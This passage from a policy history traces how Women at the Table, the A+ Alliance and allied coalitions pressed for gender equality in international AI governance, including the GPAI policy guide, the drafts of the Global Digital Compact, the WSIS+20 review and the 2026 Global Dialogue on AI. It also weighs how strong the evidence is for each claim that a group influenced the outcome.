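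This process was easier to enter than the treaty talks, because anyone could comment on the draft between 10 March and 28 April 2025. Women at the Table may have responded, but no submission from it is on record, and the consultation notice does not list respondents (Council of Europe, 2025). Other organisations were certainly making similar points. Equinet reported to the expert group on its work on technical standards. During the consultation, the Council's Conference of INGOs, its assembly of international NGOs, produced *Combating gender bias and promoting women's rights in artificial intelligence and Sciences* (2025), which calls on states to regulate every stage of AI in the interest of gender equality. This is close to what the Alliance had wanted since 2019, so similar wording in the final Recommendation would be weak evidence of the Alliance's influence.

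### The Global Partnership on AI's gender project

The Alliance's network had a small part in a project on diversity and gender equality in AI at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that started in 2020 and partnered with the OECD in 2024. The project produced a main report and a shorter guide for officials, Hellegren Létourneau's *Policy Guide for Implementing Transformative AI Policy Recommendations*, in November 2024. Paola Ricaurte Quijano of Tecnológico de Monterrey and Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, led the work.

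The guide's acknowledgements name Wanda Muñoz twice and list her affiliation as the Feminist AI Research Network, which the Alliance built up from 2021. She was one of twelve people, including academics and staff of the OECD and UNESCO, who first proposed the project, and one of ten in the working sessions that shaped the guide. Selene Yang, also affiliated with the network, worked as a research consultant.

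It is less clear whether Muñoz acted for the network. The guide marks both women as contracted parties, meaning the Partnership's centres of expertise hired them to contribute. An affiliation listed after a person's name doesn't prove that the organisation sent her or approved what she said. The guide mentions no submission from the network, and its acknowledgements don't include Women at the Table or the A+ Alliance. However, academics with several affiliations often give only one or two, so the list may understate how many participants had ties to the network.

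Funding is another possible connection. Three staff members of Canada's IDRC, which funds the Alliance's research, sat on the project's advisory group of about 30. A funder that supports feminist AI research in several places could easily bring the same people and ideas together, even if the Alliance lobbied no one.

Several of the guide's 14 recommendations go further than the Alliance's 2019 demands, notably the call for mandatory human rights impact assessments. The guide also recommends that governments fund new approaches to design, make information about AI systems accessible, hold public bodies accountable for their algorithms, and give affected groups a legal right to take part before a system goes into use.

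The recommendations on justice are the most practical. A woman rejected by a bank's model can't see how it scored her or find out that it scored others wrongly too. The guide would ease the burden of proof for people in her position and let equality bodies start cases themselves. It would also permit the processing of sensitive personal data. Developers who can't record a protected characteristic will struggle to test for bias based on it.

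None of the guide's 14 headings mentions women, procurement or affirmative action. The guide refers instead to marginalised groups and to "substantive equality", an older concept in human rights law that measures equality by people's actual circumstances rather than by identical treatment. The Alliance shares that aim, but so do many feminist and anti-discrimination lawyers.

On the four grades of evidence, Muñoz's role is a well-documented presence with partial attribution. The guide gives her substantive credit for helping to start the project but doesn't connect her to any particular recommendation. This is better evidence of reach than anything in the treaty talks, but the guide has much less authority than the treaty because the Partnership's expert working group released it without approval from the member governments of either the Partnership or the OECD.

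## The Global Digital Compact and later UN talks, 2021–2026

Women at the Table and the A+ Alliance were much more visible in the work on the Global Digital Compact than in that on the Council of Europe treaty, though they nearly always acted through coalitions. Governments adopted the Compact, which covers digital policy from internet access to AI, at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024. The Compact has a separate principle on gender equality, for which several campaigners have since claimed credit, but its section on AI does not mention women or gender.

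### Coalitions and their demands, 2021–2023

The earliest of these coalitions came out of the Generation Equality Forum, which UN Women, the UN's gender equality agency, convened in 2021. The forum set up Action Coalitions of governments, companies, foundations and civil society groups, including one on technology and innovation. Generation Equality's *A call to place gender equality* lists 14 leaders of that coalition, including the A+ Alliance, Microsoft, the Rockefeller Foundation, UNICEF and five governments. The Alliance's claim to have co-led the coalition is therefore accurate. The call does not list Women at the Table under its own name or describe what any leader did.

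The Action Coalition issued its call during the UN's public consultation on the Compact, which ran until the end of March 2023. It wanted a feminist approach that would include marginalised people, consider overlapping kinds of discrimination, and give women an equal part in decisions. On AI, it asked for regulation based on human rights and for routine gender impact assessments, which check how a technology affects women before it does harm. The Alliance and Women at the Table endorsed the call, along with 46 other organisations, from local women's groups to the mobile operators' trade body.

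On 14 March 2023, the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of digital rights groups, and UNFPA, the UN's population agency, held a consultation in New York during the Commission on the Status of Women. The resulting joint submission, published by the Alliance for Universal Digital Rights, names 17 participants, including Women at the Table. It endorsed the Action Coalition's call and added requests for a binding human rights framework and action against the market power of global platforms. None of its four main demands mentions AI. The list of participants does not show who wrote or approved the text.

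Nine organisations started the Gender in Digital Coalition the same year. The coalition lists its founders as the Alliance for Universal Digital Rights, APC, Derechos Digitales, Equality Now, IT for Change, Pollicy, Women at the Table, UNFPA and UN Women. UNFPA and UN Women are UN bodies, so the coalition had members inside the system it was lobbying.

APC's *The Feminist Principles for Including Gender in the GDC* contains the campaign's most detailed demands on AI. Its ten principles drew partly on the March consultation, and other groups could sign them. Under the principles, governments would ban surveillance tools that cannot comply with human rights law, and suspend the sale and use of high-risk AI until safeguards exist. Developers would disclose their datasets and algorithms, and assess a system's effects on human rights and gender before deploying it.

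UN Women's *Placing Gender Equality at the Heart of the Global Digital Compact* called for liability for harm caused by AI, a ban on systems that fall below baseline standards, and access for researchers to examine AI models. It also called for governments to attach gender targets to public purchases of digital technology, a measure close to the procurement rules that Women at the Table had demanded in 2019. None of these texts called for trials of algorithms that allocate benefits to women.

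### Gender in the drafts and the adopted Compact

Governments negotiated the Compact between April and September 2024. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* reproduces the zero draft, the version that opened the talks. Across the drafts, gender language became stronger in some places and weaker in others.

| Subject | Zero draft | Draft of 26 June 2024 | Adopted Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender principle | Women's participation and leadership; an end to online violence | Similar, but without the promise to empower women and girls | Restores that promise |
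| Measuring online violence | Violence against women and girls | All violence, including sexual and gender-based | All violence and abuse, with no mention of gender |
| Basic digital skills | 80 percent of women and men | 80 percent of persons | As many people as possible |
| Women in science and technology | No commitment | No commitment | Promote participation in all roles and at all levels |
| AI standards | Should uphold gender equality, among other values | Gender equality removed | Gender equality still absent |

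The zero draft already included the gender principle, so any campaigner who influenced its inclusion did so before the negotiations, probably during the 2023 consultations. UN Women had wanted a stand-alone goal on gender equality with its own commitments. The *Global Digital Compact* instead lists gender equality as one of 13 principles that guide its five objectives.

The adopted text still describes sexual and gender-based violence as an urgent problem, but the commitment to measure it changed. United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), the draft of 11 July, would have committed governments to developing methods for tracking violence "including sexual and gender-based violence". The adopted commitment covers violence and abuse in general, so a government could fulfil it with figures that do not separate attacks on women from other abuse.

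The late commitment on women in science and technology matches a request in the feminist principles. But UN Women had asked for much the same thing, and many governments have done so for decades, so the match is poor evidence of any one group's influence.

The Compact calls on companies to carry out human rights due diligence and impact assessments throughout a technology's life. This provision resembles the Alliance's 2019 demand for assessment and testing, but it was already in the zero draft and builds on the UN's existing principles for business. The assessments are voluntary and need not examine gender. The Compact contains no moratorium on high-risk AI.

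It also does not include gender conditions for public purchasing. The zero draft had a clause under which governments would write environmental principles into their rules for buying digital equipment. So the drafters were at first willing to consider using public purchasing for a social aim, but they applied it only to the environment. That clause was gone by the next draft.

### The missing reference to gender in the AI section

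The most telling change concerns AI standards, the technical rules companies follow for building and testing systems. In May 2024, the draft in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) still called for standards that uphold "safety, reliability, sustainability, gender equality and human rights". By 26 June, the text in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) had dropped gender equality but kept the other four values, so general shortening is unlikely to explain the deletion. The number of the UN development goal on gender equality still appears in brackets after the sentence. No government has publicly explained the change.

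Helene Molinier, who leads the Action Coalition's work at UN Women, raised the gap in December 2024 at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy. She welcomed the gender principle but said the final draft had no references to gender equality on newer topics such as AI. She warned that women risked being excluded from both the economic benefits of AI and decisions about its use (Internet Governance Forum, *OF 32 Shaping an equal digital future with WSIS+20 & Beijing+30*, session transcript, 2024).

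Her description of the AI section is correct, though the loss was small. The zero draft and the May draft each mentioned gender equality only once in that section. Restoring the reference would have given women's groups something to cite in standards meetings, but it would not have required companies to test hiring or credit models for bias against women.

Isabel de Sola, from the office of the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, spoke next. She argued that the Compact put gender equality and AI governance "side by side", and said the UN would keep the principle in mind as it carried out the AI commitments, though she admitted that this was rather abstract. She also said that current models would probably not work well for women because their data came mostly from a few languages and left out many women, especially in rural areas.

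De Sola's reading is also fair, since the principles apply to the whole Compact. But the AI section has no commitment that puts the gender principle into practice. A government that sets up an AI training programme attended only by men would ignore the principle, yet it could still report the programme as progress on AI. Molinier wanted clear targets and accountability to prevent this.

### Competing claims to the gender principle

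Caitlin Kraft-Buchman, the head of Women at the Table, spoke from the audience at the same session. She called the paragraph on gender a powerful opportunity and said "we worked very hard to incorporate" it. She did not say whether "we" meant Women at the Table, the Alliance or the wider coalition.

Others at the session could also claim credit. Roy Eriksson, a Finnish ambassador, said that gender equality had been among Finland's top priorities in the negotiations. Molinier credited the members of the Action Coalition, ten governments that had issued their own appeal a year earlier, and the civil society groups behind the feminist principles. In 2026 the Gender in Digital Coalition wrote that civil society advocacy under its leadership had secured the principle.

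These accounts are compatible, partly because they describe many of the same organisations. Finland and the A+ Alliance both helped lead the Action Coalition. UN Women hosted it and co-founded the Gender in Digital Coalition with Women at the Table. Molinier's praise is the closest to an official attribution, but it did not name Women at the Table, and UN Women had itself campaigned for the principle, so she was partly assessing her own agency's work.

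The principle was probably a collective result in which Women at the Table had a real but unmeasured share, so it should not be counted as a separate success for each of the nine founders. The organisation attended the March 2023 consultation, endorsed the Action Coalition's call and helped start the coalition that kept up the pressure.

Records of such meetings can contain basic errors. The summary in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #32 Shaping an equal digital future with WSIS+20 & Beijing+30* (2024) lists Kraft-Buchman as a speaker from Women at the Table and the Alliance, but later describes her as being from UN Women. Anyone relying on the later passage would credit her proposals to the wrong organisation.

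### What Kraft-Buchman asked for in her own name

Kraft-Buchman's recommendations are more distinctive than the coalitions' texts. ITU's *AI for Good*, an impact report on the agency's AI summit, includes five she presented in 2024. Three closely follow the 2019 demands: open datasets with separate data for women and men, procurement rules with hard targets, and pilots in which AI allocates subsidies or scholarships to women whom earlier systems left out. She again wrote of correcting women's influence to be "proportionate to the population".

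The 2024 recommendation mainly changes the pilots' label. Women at the Table called them affirmative action for algorithms in 2019, but the recommendation drops that term and describes them as a "positive agenda". It also adds social protection to the list of benefits. The new wording may be easier for governments to accept, especially where affirmative action is legally or politically contentious, but it doesn't remove the legal problem of treating men and women differently.

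The 2019 recommendation on impact assessments included a framework for self-assessment. In 2024 she wanted governments to mandate the assessments, which would cover human rights and the environment as well as gender. She also added a public right to know when an algorithm has made a decision about someone and to contest it, which was not a separate demand among the twelve made in 2019.

Four of the twelve older demands concerned the representation of women, including in design teams, but none of the five recommendations does. Kraft-Buchman said that science and technology education alone would not be enough. The five recommendations focus on what AI systems do to women, whereas much of the Compact's gender language concerns women's access, skills and participation.

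At the December forum she returned to public purchasing, proposing that governments reserve some contracts for businesses that women own or run, and some for businesses that address inequalities affecting women. A city that bought a benefits system from a woman-owned firm would support the firm, but the system could still misjudge women who apply for benefits. The second kind of contract could address that problem, provided the city checked the results.

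She also asked for a digital track at the Commission on the Status of Women. She asked that UN bodies use a new recommendation on equal representation in decision-making from the committee that monitors the UN's convention on women's rights. She said her side had worked hard to have the committee mention AI and technology in the recommendation, but she cited no submission or draft.

### The 2025 summit review

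In December, Kraft-Buchman also proposed a separate action line on gender in the follow-up to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which governments held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The summit's work continues under eleven action lines, or policy areas, and the UN reviewed the whole framework in 2025. ITU's representative at the session confirmed that some participants in the review were already asking for a gender line.

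The coalition made the same request during the review. Commenting on an early outline of the outcome as the Gender Digital Coalition, it argued that a separate line would bring targets, money and regular monitoring. It also asked that women hold half the places in the summit's governance bodies and that gender impact assessments of AI systems be mandatory before deployment.

The zero draft of the outcome instead called for gender equality to be a core theme of all existing action lines. This approach can reach more of the UN's work, but it makes neglect harder to spot because gender is no one's main responsibility. The coalition welcomed the provision and did not propose a separate action line in its edits.

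Paragraph 13 of the zero draft repeated the Compact's gender principle almost word for word, so the campaign for the Compact had given officials language they could reuse. The coalition suggested adding gender-diverse people alongside women and girls throughout the draft.

It also proposed a new paragraph on AI, 97bis, that would make gender equality a core principle of AI governance. The paragraph supports gender-disaggregated data and algorithmic impact assessments throughout a system's life, both of which Women at the Table had demanded in 2019. It is softer than the coalition's earlier comments because it calls the assessments "key tools" but does not make them compulsory.

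The resemblance to the 2019 demands does not show that Women at the Table wrote the paragraph. Any of the eight other founders could have supplied it. The coalition cited a General Assembly resolution as precedent for the paragraph and gave similar sources for most of its edits. This tactic is sensible because diplomats find it easier to accept wording that their governments have already approved. It also means that a match between these edits and the final outcome, General Assembly resolution 80/173, would be weak evidence of influence unless the drafting records showed that the wording came from the coalition.

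### The Global Dialogue on AI

In the Compact, governments also agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The coalition sent written proposals before the first Dialogue. The submission is dated 7 May 2025, evidently a slip for 2026, because it discusses an AI summit held in India in early 2026. Derechos Digitales' *Gender in Digital Coalition written submission to the UN Global Dialogue* (2026) gives its publication date as 14 May 2026.

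Its main demand was again binding checks before a system goes into use. In the earlier bank example, a gender impact assessment should reveal the 200 creditworthy women whom the model had misjudged. It would not by itself justify the other 150 loans needed to match the number of men. Those loans depend on the Alliance's idea of active correction. The submission includes neither active correction nor procurement targets.

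The coalition considered assessment insufficient for some uses of AI. It wanted clear prohibitions, or "red lines", on harmful applications such as abusive deepfakes, and a moratorium on systems that violate human rights. It also objected to companies taking data from communities in poorer countries without getting their consent or sharing the benefits with them. Women there often label data and moderate content for AI companies, in insecure jobs that the Dialogue's list of themes largely omitted.

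In its submission, the coalition wanted countries to cooperate in monitoring AI-related abuse of women across borders, but warned that governments could use the same monitoring against activists and journalists. It therefore asked for independent civil society oversight. It also wanted gender equality to be a "named, tracked, and reported outcome" of the Dialogue, because it had seen general promises to include gender go unfulfilled.

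The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists recurring themes from the co-chairs' summary, including gaps between countries, infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children. Gender equality is not on CADE's short list, although participants may have discussed it under human rights.

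Later that month, five civil society coalitions published their own account, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). Of the Gender in Digital Coalition's members, only the civil society groups co-wrote it, which excludes UN Women and UNFPA. The report is therefore a clearer record of what campaigners wanted, but because five coalitions wrote it together, it is even harder to trace a recommendation to Women at the Table.
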